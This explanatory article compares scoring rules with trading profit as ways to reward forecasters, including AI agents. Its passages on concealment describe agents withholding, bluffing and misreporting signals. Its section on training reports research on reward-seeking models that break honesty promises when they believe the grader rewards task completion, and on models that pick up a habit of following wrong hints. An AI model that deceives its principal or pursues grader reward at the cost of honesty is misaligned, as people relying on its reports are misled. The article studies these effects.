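# Why agents rewarded for trading profit conceal beliefs that scoring rules would elicit

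## How does paying for a forecast differ from paying for a trade?

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event as a number between 0 and 1. The person or organisation that wants a forecast, called the principal, often has to get it from a better-informed person or program and choose how to reward them. The principal can use a score, which compares the stated probability with what later happens. Another option is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so the principal can read the price as a probability. Both methods reward knowledge, but they differ in whether they also reward sharing it. Economists have studied the two sides of this difference separately, with elicitation theory covering how to get people to state what they believe and market microstructure theory covering how trades carry private information into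 prices.

Suppose that, based on public evidence, the chance that a regulator approves a certain drug by June is 0.5. An agent also has a private signal, meaning evidence that nobody else has, and so believes the chance is 0.7. The agent cares only about its expected pay, which is the average of the possible payments weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

### Payment by score

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Even a plausible formula can reward dishonest reports. If the principal pays the agent whatever probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, an agent that believes an event has probability 0.7 earns 0.58 on average by reporting 0.7 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). It earns 0.7 on average by reporting 1, so it should claim to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*,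 find the same fault in the version of this rule for continuous quantities, which encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the values they think most likely.

Weather forecasters ran into the problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the verification formulas of his day led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since working out which forecast would score well was often easier than working out the weather. His remedy was to square the error. In the yes/no form now usual, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. Write *p* for the agent's belief and *r* for its report. Its expected score is

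*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

= *r*² − 2*pr* + *p*

= (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not contain *r*, so the agent's report does not affect it. The squared term is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The agent's single best report is therefore its true belief, whatever that is.

For the agent who believes the probability is 0.7, the unavoidable part of the expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and reporting 0.9 raises the expected score to 0.25. The table adds a few other reports and the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A higher log score is better.

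| Report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

The scores in both columns are best at a report of 0.7, but the two rules penalize errors differently. The Brier score penalizes overstating by 0.2 and understating by 0.2 equally. The log score penalizes this agent nearly twice as much for the overstatement, and a claim of certainty exposes it to an unlimited loss. Under either rule, small departures from the true belief add little to the expected penalty. A report of 0.75, for example, adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. The incentive to be honest is therefore weak close to the true belief, which matters when the agent has some other motive to misreport.

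Brier's own example shows that the rule also rewards skill. His scale adds the errors on "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, double the modern range, and lower scores are better. It rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, and one who said 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts distinguished wet periods from dry ones fairly well and scored 0.19.

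A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper may give the forecaster no incentive to report its exact belief. Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design* that a constant payment is proper, since the forecaster earns the same whatever it reports. A less obvious example is the rule that pays 1 when the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs. A forecaster that gives an outcome a 0.7 probability earns 0.7 on average whether it reports 0.51 or 0.99, so the rule elicits which outcome it thinks is more likely but not how likely.

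All the regular proper rules for a yes/no event have one form. Take any convex function *G* on the interval from 0 to 1, that is, a curve that never bends downwards, and write *G*′ for its slope. Gneiting and Raftery show that the rule must pay

*G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*) if the event happens, and *G*(*r*) − *rG*′(*r*) if it does not.

Averaging the two payments with weights *p* and 1 − *p* gives an expected reward of *G*(*r*) + *G*′(*r*)(*p* − *r*). This is the height, at *p*, of the line tangent to the curve at *r*. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangent lines, so the highest expected reward is *G*(*p*), which the agent gets by reporting *p*. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report earns less and the rule is strictly proper. Choosing *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*) gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and *G*(*p*) = *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) gives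 the log score. The gap between the curve and the tangent at *p* is the expected reward the agent loses by reporting *r* instead of *p*, so a principal who cares most about some range of probabilities can increase that loss by bending the curve more sharply there.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with being the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and John McCarthy, who later designed the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement of properness, in 1956. In its account, Leonard Savage had made proper scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability by 1971. Border, however, finds Brier's argument hard to follow and gives I. J. Good's proof for the log score as the first he can vouch for.

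All of this assumes that the agent cares about its expected score and nothing else its report might affect. Other people's beliefs then don't affect its expected score or its best report. If everyone else already believed 0.7, the agent's expected Brier score would still be 0.21 and its best report would still be 0.7.

### Payment by trade

Now the agent trades instead of being scored. It values a contract on the drug's approval at 0.70, so if it buys one at 0.50, it expects a profit of 0.20. At a price of 0.70 it would expect to make nothing, and above 0.70 it would do better to sell.

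The largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, use order books, which are lists of standing offers to buy and sell that the exchange matches with incoming trades. Suppose buyers in the drug market bid 0.48, and sellers offer 100 contracts at 0.52, 100 at 0.58, 100 at 0.66 and more at 0.72. The spread is the gap between 0.48 and 0.52. The agent values each contract at 0.70, so it should buy the first three lots but not the contracts at 0.72. It pays 176 for 300 contracts that it values at 210, for an expected profit of 34. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula as the size of the position times the difference between probability and price, minus a loss from price impact, the amount by which a trade moves the price against the trader. Here that is 300 × (0.70 − 0.52) = 54, minus 20 because the later contracts cost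 more than the first.

A trader using an order book must also wait for somebody to take the other side. A market scoring rule, which is an automated and subsidised market, removes this wait. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) notes this advantage for markets with few participants.

In either kind of market, the agent profits from the gap between its belief and the price, and disclosure closes that gap. Suppose the agent publishes its signal before buying anything, and the other traders find it convincing. Sellers withdraw their offers at 0.52, 0.58 and 0.66, buyers raise their bids, and the price settles at 0.70. The agent's expected profit has fallen from 34 to zero, even though it knows as much about the drug as before and its forecast has become more useful to everyone.

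No market design can eliminate mispricing in advance and still pay people to gather information. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on information leakage in prediction markets, restates Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 argument that if prices already reflected all information, nobody would recover the cost of gathering it. On this argument, some mispricing has to persist, and informed traders earn in proportion to their advantage. Disclosing their information would remove the profit that makes research worthwhile.

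However, a trader has reason to conceal a belief only while it still plans to trade on it. Once the agent holds its 300 contracts and intends to buy no more, publishing its belief does it no harm. It may even help, because the agent could then sell at 0.70 immediately instead of waiting until June.

### Four forms of concealment

"Concealment" covers several kinds of conduct with different costs.

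The agent may choose not to trade. This leaves the price unchanged but earns nothing unless a better opportunity comes later, for example when another trader's information makes the agent's own signal more valuable. An observer should be cautious about inferring a motive, because an agent with a belief of 0.70 and no wish to hide it would also have stayed out if the lowest offer in the book had been 0.72.

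An agent paid for trading profit may trade on a signal late or only in part. If sellers offer 100 new contracts at 0.52 every day, the agent can buy 100 a day for three days and expect to make 54, compared with 34 from buying all at once. During those three days, the price stays below what the agent believes the contract is worth. Withholding a signal includes keeping silent about it, not trading on it, and trading on it late or in part.

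The agent may bluff by trading against its own belief. Suppose it values a contract at 0.70 but sells 50 at 0.48, for an expected loss of 0.22 each, or 11 in all. If other traders take the sale as bad news about the drug and offer 300 contracts at 0.44, the agent can buy those for an expected profit of 78. Bluffing fails if nobody reacts or if another informed trader buys first, so it carries a risk that waiting in an otherwise uninformed market does not.

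Finally, the agent may misreport when asked, which requires a channel outside the market, such as a message board or a direct question from the principal. In the experiment in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), AI traders could post public messages, in which they were free to lie about their signals or omit them, and could keep private notes for their own later turns. Misreporting puts no money directly at risk, whereas a bluff in the market does. The first three kinds of conduct harm a principal who relies on the price, even if everything the agent says is true, while misreporting can harm one who relies on the agent's word.

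### When a report cannot affect profit

Suppose the principal asks for the agent's belief through a sealed channel and neither trades on the answer nor passes it on. The agent's profit is then the same whether it answers 0.7, 0.5 or 0.1, as with Border's constant payment. Trading profit gives the agent no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, so its answer depends on something else, which might be habit, instructions, or a slight suspicion that the channel leaks.

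The agent is no longer indifferent to reporting honestly once others can act on its answer. If the principal might buy contracts itself or publish the figure, an honest report of 0.7 puts the agent's expected profit of 34 at risk, so the agent does strictly better by hiding its belief.

Scoring the report helps, but it doesn't always make the agent report its true belief. In the sealed case, any strictly proper score, however small, makes the truth the unique best answer. In the open case, suppose other traders take the agent's report at face value and move the price to it, and the agent can then buy *n* contracts at that price. Understating its belief by *d* earns the agent *nd* in trading profit. If the principal charges the agent *k* times its Brier score, the understatement costs *kd*². The agent does best at *d* = *n*/(2*k*), as long as that leaves a report between 0 and 1. With 300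 contracts and *k* = 3,000, an agent that believes 0.70 reports 0.65. A larger *k* shrinks the distortion, but no finite *k* removes it, because the gain is proportional to *d* and the cost to *d*², so a small enough understatement always gains more than it costs. Real traders would discount the report of someone who stands to profit from it, which weakens the motive to distort the report but also makes an honest report less useful.

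### What a reward favours and what a model learns

The calculations above are for an ideal agent that works out its best policy and follows it. A trained AI model may not do that. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces outputs and a grader rewards some of them, makes rewarded outputs more probable. The calculations show which behavior earns the most, but not which habits or aims a model acquires during training.

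Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can earn high rewards without representing reward internally. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that seeks the grader's approval also behaves just like one that pursues the intended task. To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that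 the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The pattern may not be general, since vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

Training can also spread behavior that isn't itself rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that one training step changes the average level of any trait visible in a model's outputs by a covariance, so the trait spreads if the step tends to raise the probability of outputs that show it. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers, and included a user's hint in each question. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests.

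The same mechanism can affect the indifferent trader. If developers train a model on profit in markets where other traders can read its reports, profitable episodes will tend to include evasive reports, and training will make evasion more common. The model may then stay evasive when its principal later asks through a sealed channel, although evasion earns it nothing there. Galanis gives a small example of behavior that differs from what incentives alone would suggest. In his markets, a trader loses no profit by revealing its signal on its last turn, yet none of the AI traders revealed more at that point.

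## Can trading profit stand in for an accuracy score?

Someone choosing which of several forecasters to believe could compare their scores or their trading profits. Profit is appealing because traders who are wrong lose money, and their losses are hard to dispute. The simplest test of whether profit can replace a score is a single trade with no later rounds. The trader then has no reason to hide its belief, so if the trade fails to reveal that belief, the cause is the market or the betting rule.

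### What one trade reveals

Suppose contracts on the drug's approval sell at 0.60 in any quantity, and a risk-neutral trader, one that cares only about expected profit, has 60 to spend. If it believes the probability of approval is 0.61, it expects to make 0.01 on each contract and buys 100. If it believes the probability is 0.99, it expects to make 0.39 on each and also buys 100. In both cases it gains 40 if the regulator approves the drug and loses 60 if not, so an observer learns only that the belief is above 0.60. The trade therefore works like the rule that pays a forecaster for naming the more likely outcome, except that the dividing line is the price instead of 0.5.

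Profit reveals less about a trader's beliefs when there is a gap between the buying and selling prices. If buyers bid 0.58 and sellers ask 0.62, a trader that believes the probability is 0.59 and one that believes it is 0.61 will both do nothing. Over a hundred such events, one might prove clearly more accurate than the other, but both would show zero profit.

Johnstone (2007), in *Economic Darwinism*, concluded from simulations that gamblers should trust the analyst with the best past probability score over the one with the largest past profit, even if they only want to make money. In his model, anonymous gamblers queue to bet against a risk-neutral bookmaker, and rival analysts supply the probabilities. The Brier and log scores were more likely to rank the analysts correctly than either a count of their wrong calls or what he called the "Kelly score", the profit from betting on each analyst's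 forecasts with stakes that maximize the expected logarithm of wealth.

The economist Robin Hanson explained the result on the blog Overcoming Bias. A forecast inside the bid-ask spread can improve a trader's score but not their profit. Where no market exists, a forecaster can earn a score but no profit. Hanson said profit could reveal as much as the log score only if traders maximize log wealth and face no spread. But he also thought it was harder to pick a flattering measure of profit than a flattering score.

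### Stakes that reveal a belief

Hanson's exception works because a trader that maximizes log wealth varies its stake with its confidence. Say it has wealth *W* and spends a fraction *f* of it on contracts at price *q*. Its wealth becomes *W*(1 − *f* + *f*/*q*) if the event happens and *W*(1 − *f*) if it does not. With belief *p* above the price, the trader chooses *f* to maximize

*p* log(1 − *f* + *f*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

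and the best choice is *f* = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). This is the Kelly fraction, named after John Kelly, who published the criterion in 1956. At a price of 0.60, the trader stakes 2.5% of its wealth if it believes 0.61, 25% if it believes 0.70 and 97.5% if it believes 0.99. An observer who sees the fraction can work back to the belief, since *p* = *q* + *f*(1 − *q*).

The profit carries the same information. Putting the Kelly fraction into the two wealth formulas gives final wealth of *Wp*/*q* if the event happens and *W*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it does not. Log wealth therefore changes by log *p* − log *q* in the first case and log(1 − *p*) − log(1 − *q*) in the second. Each change is the log score of the trader's forecast minus the log score of the price, so over many events a Kelly bettor's log wealth grows by its total log-score advantage over the market.

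However, the observer has to know the trader's wealth and attitude to risk. A stake of 100 at a price of 0.60 implies a belief of 0.70 if the trader has 400, and 0.61 if it has 4,000. Many gamblers cautiously bet half the Kelly fraction. At the same price, one whose belief is 0.80 would stake 25% of their wealth, just as a full Kelly bettor would with a belief of 0.70. Risk aversion also affects the value of a forecast. Johnstone (2011) points out in *Economic interpretation of probabilities estimated by maximum likelihood or score* that a highly risk-averse investor may need a much bolder forecast than a risk-tolerant one to get the same benefit.

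Kelly profits did better in a more recent simulation. In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, Beuoy (2026) treats forecasting models as Kelly bettors and judges them by how their bankrolls grow. This generally distinguished correct models from incorrect ones better than the average log or Brier score did. His models bet against each other, not a bookmaker, and he designed the method for forecasts that change over time, such as a team's chance of winning during a game. A model's bankroll can rise or fall each time the forecasts move, before the result is known. The disagreement with Johnstone therefore probably comes more from the kinds of market the two simulated than from Kelly betting itself.

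### A market in which profit is a difference between scores

The market scoring rule described in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) removes the need to know anyone's wealth or attitude to risk, as long as traders maximize expected profit. It is a scoring rule that people share in sequence. The market always displays a current probability, which anyone may replace. When the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the probability they entered minus the score of the one they replaced.

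A trader cannot change the earlier report, so the amount that report subtracts from the trader's payment is fixed. The trader therefore maximizes its expected payment by maximizing the expected score of its own report, which under a strictly proper rule means reporting its belief.

The arrangement costs the sponsor little, because each trader in effect pays off the one before. If three traders move the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.8, then to 0.7, the scores at 0.6 and 0.8 are each added once and subtracted once, so the sponsor pays only the score at 0.7 minus the score at 0.5. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the cost depends only on the first and last reports, however many people trade in between.

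The logarithmic version uses the log score multiplied by a constant *b*, which the sponsor chooses. A trader who moves the probability of an event from *q* to *r* receives *b* log(*r*/*q*) if the event happens and *b* log((1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*)) if it does not. If its belief is *p* and it moves the market all the way there, its expected profit is

*b*[*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))].

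The expression in brackets is the relative entropy between the belief and the old price, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues note in *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2010) that the sponsor of a market with *n* possible outcomes can lose at most *b* log *n*. With *b* = 100, the sponsor of a yes/no market can lose at most about 69.

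Suppose a trader believes the probability is 0.8 when the market price is 0.5, again with *b* = 100. The table compares moving the price to 0.8 with stopping short of it and with overshooting it.

| New price | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it does not | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33.6 | −51.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 47.0 | −91.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | 58.8 | −160.9 | 14.8 |

Treating the rule as a market maker, a dealer always ready to buy or sell, gives the same figures. To move the price from 0.5 to 0.8, the trader buys about 139 contracts for about 92. The first costs 0.50 and the last nearly 0.80. A trader who values each contract at 0.80 gives up 2.6 in expected profit by stopping at 0.7, because contracts are still for sale below 0.80. If it continues to 0.9, it pays more than 0.80 for the extra contracts, up to 0.90 for the last. For very small trades the buying and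 selling prices are the same, so even a trader who believes the probability is 0.51 expects to profit from buying at 0.50. This argument covers only a single trade, and Chen and colleagues warn that a trader who can return later may gain by misleading others first.

Even here, profit measures accuracy relative to the price the trader found. Suppose one trader moves the price to 0.8, and a second trader who also believes 0.8 arrives afterwards. The second trader earns nothing, although its forecast is just as good, and a ranking by profit would put the first far ahead because it came earlier. That ranking is right for some purposes. *Log-optimal economic evaluation of probability forecasts* defends the commercial view that a forecast is worth what it adds to the best portfolio already available, and on that view a duplicate of a known forecast has no value. But a principal who wants to know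 which forecaster to consult next time would be wrong to think the second trader worse than the first.

### How a worse forecast can earn more

The large exchanges use order books, in which a trader chooses its own stake and the price may hardly move in response. Gu and colleagues worked out in July 2026 how profit and accuracy are related there. Their starting point is what they call a proper betting strategy, in which the size of the bet comes from a scoring rule. For the Brier score, the trader buys contracts in proportion to the difference between its forecast and the price. For the log score, it uses the difference between their logarithms. They prove that the expected profit of such a strategy is

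score gap + Bregman divergence − liquidity loss.

The score gap is the expected score of the forecast minus that of the price, with higher scores better. The Bregman divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price. Every proper scoring rule has a convex curve *G* behind it, and the divergence is the height of *G* at the price above the tangent to *G* at the forecast. For the Brier score, this is a squared distance. The liquidity loss is the cost of price impact.

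In their example, the forecast is 0.9, the price is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.6. They add the errors on both outcomes, as Brier did, and reverse the sign. The forecast then has an expected score of −0.66 and the price −0.50, so the score gap is −0.16 and the market is more accurate. The divergence between forecast and price is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. With no liquidity loss, the expected profit is −0.16 + 0.32 = 0.16. Calculating the profit directly gives the same result, because the strategy amounts to buying 1.6 contracts at 0.50 that are worth 0.60 each. The forecaster overestimates the probability but still makes money, because it only needs to be right that the price is too low.

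Applying the formula to two better forecasts makes the problem plainer.

| Forecast (price 0.5, truth 0.6) | Score gap | Divergence | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.65 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | −0.16 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The forecaster who states the exact truth earns a quarter of what the exaggerator earns. All three forecasters make 20% on the money they spend, so the exaggerator earns more only because it bets more. A contest that ranks traders by total profit therefore rewards overconfidence whenever the trader is on the right side of the price and can buy without moving it.

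A market scoring rule removes this reward for exaggerating. In the Brier version, buying those 1.6 contracts would raise the price from 0.5 to 0.9. The exaggerator would pay an average of 0.70 for contracts worth 0.60 and lose 0.16, equal to its score gap. Gu and colleagues prove that the divergence and the liquidity loss always cancel when a trader moves such a market to its forecast. In an order book they need not cancel, and a forecaster who scores better than the price is sure of a positive expected profit only if the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss.

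The size of each bet also matters when a forecaster trades on many events. Suppose three events are each priced at 0.5 and all three happen. A forecaster that gave 0.9 to the first and 0.45 to each of the others has an average Brier score of 0.205, better than the market's 0.25. If it stakes 1 on each event, it wins 1 on the first and loses 1 on each of the others, for a net loss of 1. If it stakes in proportion to the gap between its forecast and the price, with 0.4 on the first event and 0.05 on each of the others, it gains 0.3.

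Kelly stakes do not give the same protection, because they are calculated as if the bettor's forecast were true. In another of the paper's examples, three outcomes have true probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The market gives them 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and the forecaster, who is slightly closer to the truth by Brier score, gives them 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. A Kelly bettor using that forecast loses 28% of its wealth on average, while the proper betting strategy for the Brier score makes money. Gu and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial changes such as doubling every bet, no other strategy guarantees a profit to every forecaster who beats the market on score, though the guaranteed profit may not be the largest possible.

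### How AI forecasters have fared

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns et al., 2025) compared scores and returns for 23 language models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that draws its questions from Kalshi. Every model received the same news and market prices and stated a probability for each contract. The researchers then simulated a $1 bet on each contract, on the side the model's forecast made more attractive. The comparison covered 1,367 events that had resolved before October 11, 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport. A return of 1 in the table means breaking even.

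| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.805 |

GPT-5 matched the market on accuracy but still lost about 6 cents on the dollar. Grok 4 ranked second among the five models by Brier score but fourth by return. Chance could explain the difference in rank, since the margin of error on Claude Sonnet 4's return was ±0.10. The betting rule may also contribute, because when the price is 0.60 it stakes the same dollar on a forecast of 0.61 as on one of 0.99. A forecast therefore affects the return only by being above or below the price, whereas its exact value affects the Brier score.

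Real trading also requires deciding when to buy, how much to buy and when to sell. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 12, 2026. The models made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, chose from a fixed list of markets and could put at most 15% of their account into any one market. All six lost money, from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The ranking depended on when it was measured. An early version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6 and led in the middle of the month, but it finished second with a loss of 20.0%.

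The same models also traded on Polymarket for the last four weeks, where they could search for markets themselves, and lost only 1.1% on average. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best return of the six, zero, because it made no trades. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions but lost 1.85% overall, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost 0.09%. A low win rate doesn't by itself indicate bad forecasting, since a trader who buys contracts at 0.05 should expect to lose most of them. But the account balances seem to be a poor basis for ranking these six models by forecasting ability.

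*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) makes this objection to Prediction Arena, arguing that profit mixes accuracy with timing, bet size and appetite for risk. Its agents submit sealed probabilities for Polymarket questions instead of trading. Each agent receives a Brier score and an "Alpha Score", which is the Brier score of the market price minus the agent's own. The Alpha Score equals what a Brier-based market scoring rule would pay an agent for moving the market price to its forecast, so it still compares the agent with the market but doesn't depend on how much the agent chooses to stake.

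Accuracy scores are noisy too. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an agent whose true advantage over the market is 0.02 needs about 350 resolved predictions to have an 80% chance of showing it, and an agent with an advantage of 0.01 needs about four times as many. The six models in Prediction Arena settled about 700 Kalshi positions between them, an average of fewer than 120 each. The agent results in *Foresight Arena* come from a simulation, so they do not show how real models would rank.

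Gu and colleagues had far more data, with 94,453 forecasts by 18 model versions on resolved Kalshi and Polymarket events. They simulated trades at the recorded buying and selling prices, assuming the trades would not move them. Five versions had a better Brier score than the market, and with bets sized by the Brier rule, all five made at least 25%. The best, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, made 38.9%, of which the score gap contributed 11.7 points and the divergence 27.2. The other 13 versions had worse scores than the market and returned between −6.8% and 16.8%, so in this test profit separated the versions that scored better than the market from those that scored worse.

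Trading profit was less reliable for ranking models within each group. With one of the prompts, GPT-5.5 had a score gap of −15.4 points and a divergence of 32.2, so it made 16.8%, much like the forecaster who said 0.9 when the truth was 0.6. Qwen 3.5+ had the worst Brier score relative to the market of all 18 but returned 5.6%, slightly more than Kimi K3, which nearly matched the market. Neither Qwen 3.5+'s return nor Kimi K3's was clearly different from zero.

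The betting rule affected returns more than the model did. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned 38.9%, but would have returned about 9% with equal stakes on every contract, which is close to the Prophet Arena rule. With Kelly stakes, it would have lost its entire bankroll. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was slightly less accurate, would have gained more than 1,200% with Kelly stakes, although the margin of error on that figure was enormous. Kelly betting compounds, and the test allowed borrowing, so one large mistaken bet could wipe out all earlier gains. These results support Johnstone's doubts about the Kelly score, at least for forecasters that are often overconfident.

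The researchers also ran a live trial on Kalshi in April and May 2026, starting with $200 and using Gemini 3 as the forecaster. Over 26 days, the agent traded in 129 markets and ended with $360.67, a gain of 80% after $26 in fees. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. The trial showed that the strategy could make money despite spreads, fees and unfilled orders, but the profit depended too heavily on six trades to be good evidence of the model's accuracy.

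One of the winning trades was on whether the US president would sign any executive order between April 19 and April 25. The price of "yes" was 0.66, but Gemini 3 put the probability at 0.31 because the order in the news dated from April 18. The agent bought "no" at 0.37, sold some of its contracts as their price rose, and held the rest until the week ended without an order. Its profit on the contracts it sold early depended on how the price moved, not on the outcome. Gu and colleagues show that for a trader who keeps adjusting its position like this, the formula still holds, but with the next market price in place of the true probability. Such a trader can profit by predicting other traders, even when it is no better than they are at predicting the event.

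When the differences in accuracy are large, scores and profits tend to agree. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses both measures to compare Kalshi's prices with poll-based forecasts of the 2024 US elections. In the national presidential race, Kalshi and the other markets without tight limits on stakes had better daily Brier scores (0.166 to 0.185) than the three poll-based models (0.241 to 0.252). A trader who believed any of those models and bet against Kalshi would have lost money in every group of presidential contests. In 24 House races with little trading, the FiveThirtyEight model scored better than Kalshi (0.192 against 0.241), and a trader who followed the model would have made a profit. In the Senate races, Kalshi scored better than FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist*, but a trader who followed the models would have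 roughly broken even.

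## Why does an informed trader release information slowly?

A trader who can return to the market has to consider its later profit, because each order it places now moves the price it will face next time. The economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model is the standard account of how fast such a trader should trade. The model includes people who lose money to the informed trader, and without them there might be no trade.

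### Why anyone trades with an informed trader

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, trade and common knowledge*, begin with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. They ask whether the trader can profit by speculating on it, and prove that under four conditions the answer is no:

- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- Earlier trading has left no exchange that would benefit everyone, so nobody still needs to trade for insurance or cash.
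- The traders agree on how to interpret any given piece of evidence, even if they began with different opinions.
- When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that everyone accepts it. Each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

Private information then cannot lead to a trade that anybody expects to gain from, and traders who dislike risk will not trade at all. Economists call this the no-trade theorem.

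The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the private reports led to a trade that everyone knew was acceptable to all and that someone expected to gain from. The traders could have agreed beforehand to make that trade whenever those circumstances arose. That agreement would have made someone better off and nobody worse off, which contradicts the assumption that earlier trading had used up every beneficial exchange.

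An example from the paper shows how the reasoning unravels a bet. Two people consider betting a dollar on whether A or B will happen, and the first wins if it is A. There are five possible clues, with these joint probabilities:

| Clue | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first person can recognise clue 5 but cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. The second can recognise clue 1 but cannot tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5. If the clue is 3, the first person knows only that it is 3 or 4, and gives A a probability of 0.20/0.30, or two-thirds. The second knows only that it is 2 or 3, and gives B a probability of two-thirds, so both want to bet.

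But the second person would refuse on seeing clue 1, which favours A. So if the first person knew only that the clue was 1 or 2, the second person's willingness to bet would mean it was 2. Clue 2 favours B, so the first should refuse. By the same argument, the second should refuse when the clue is 4 or 5. The first person can infer that the second will accept only if the clue is 2 or 3. Since the first person knows it is 3 or 4, acceptance means it is 3. Clue 3 makes A and B equally likely, so the bet is worth nothing to either person.

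The theorem again raises Grossman and Stiglitz's question of why anybody would gather information, as Milgrom and Stokey admit in a closing passage that *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) quotes. One solution is to drop the second condition and let some people trade for reasons unrelated to information about the outcome. A farmer may sell grain futures to insure a crop, and a football fan may bet on a favourite team. Economists call these people noise traders, and their losses pay for the informed trader's profits. Another solution is a subsidy, such as the one the sponsor of a market scoring rule provides.

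### One round of trading

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) relies on noise traders. A share will turn out to be worth *v*, which is normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation σᵥ. An insider knows *v* and orders *x* shares, where a negative *x* is a sale. Noise traders order a random quantity *u*, with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. Competing market makers see only the total, *y* = *x* + *u*. They set one price for all the shares, equal to their best estimate of *v*, and so break even on average.

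Suppose the insider expects the price to be *m* + λ*y*, so that λ measures price impact. Noise orders average zero, so an order of *x* shares leads to an expected price of *m* + λ*x* and an expected profit of

(*v* − *m* − λ*x*)*x*.

The insider's expected profit is highest at *x* = β(*v* − *m*), where β = 1/(2λ). The insider therefore trades in proportion to the error in the initial price and trades less when orders move the price more.

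The market makers know that the total order is β(*v* − *m*) + *u*. With normal distributions, their best estimate of *v* is a straight line in *y*, whose slope is the covariance of *v* and *y* divided by the variance of *y*:

λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²).

In equilibrium both conditions hold. Substituting λ = 1/(2β) gives β²σᵥ² = σᵤ², so

β = σᵤ/σᵥ and λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ).

The insider's orders therefore vary exactly as much as the noise traders' orders. Half the variance of the total order comes from information, and seeing the total order halves the market makers' variance for *v*. This fraction doesn't depend on the amount of noise trading. If noise orders double, the insider doubles its own order, and its profit doubles too.

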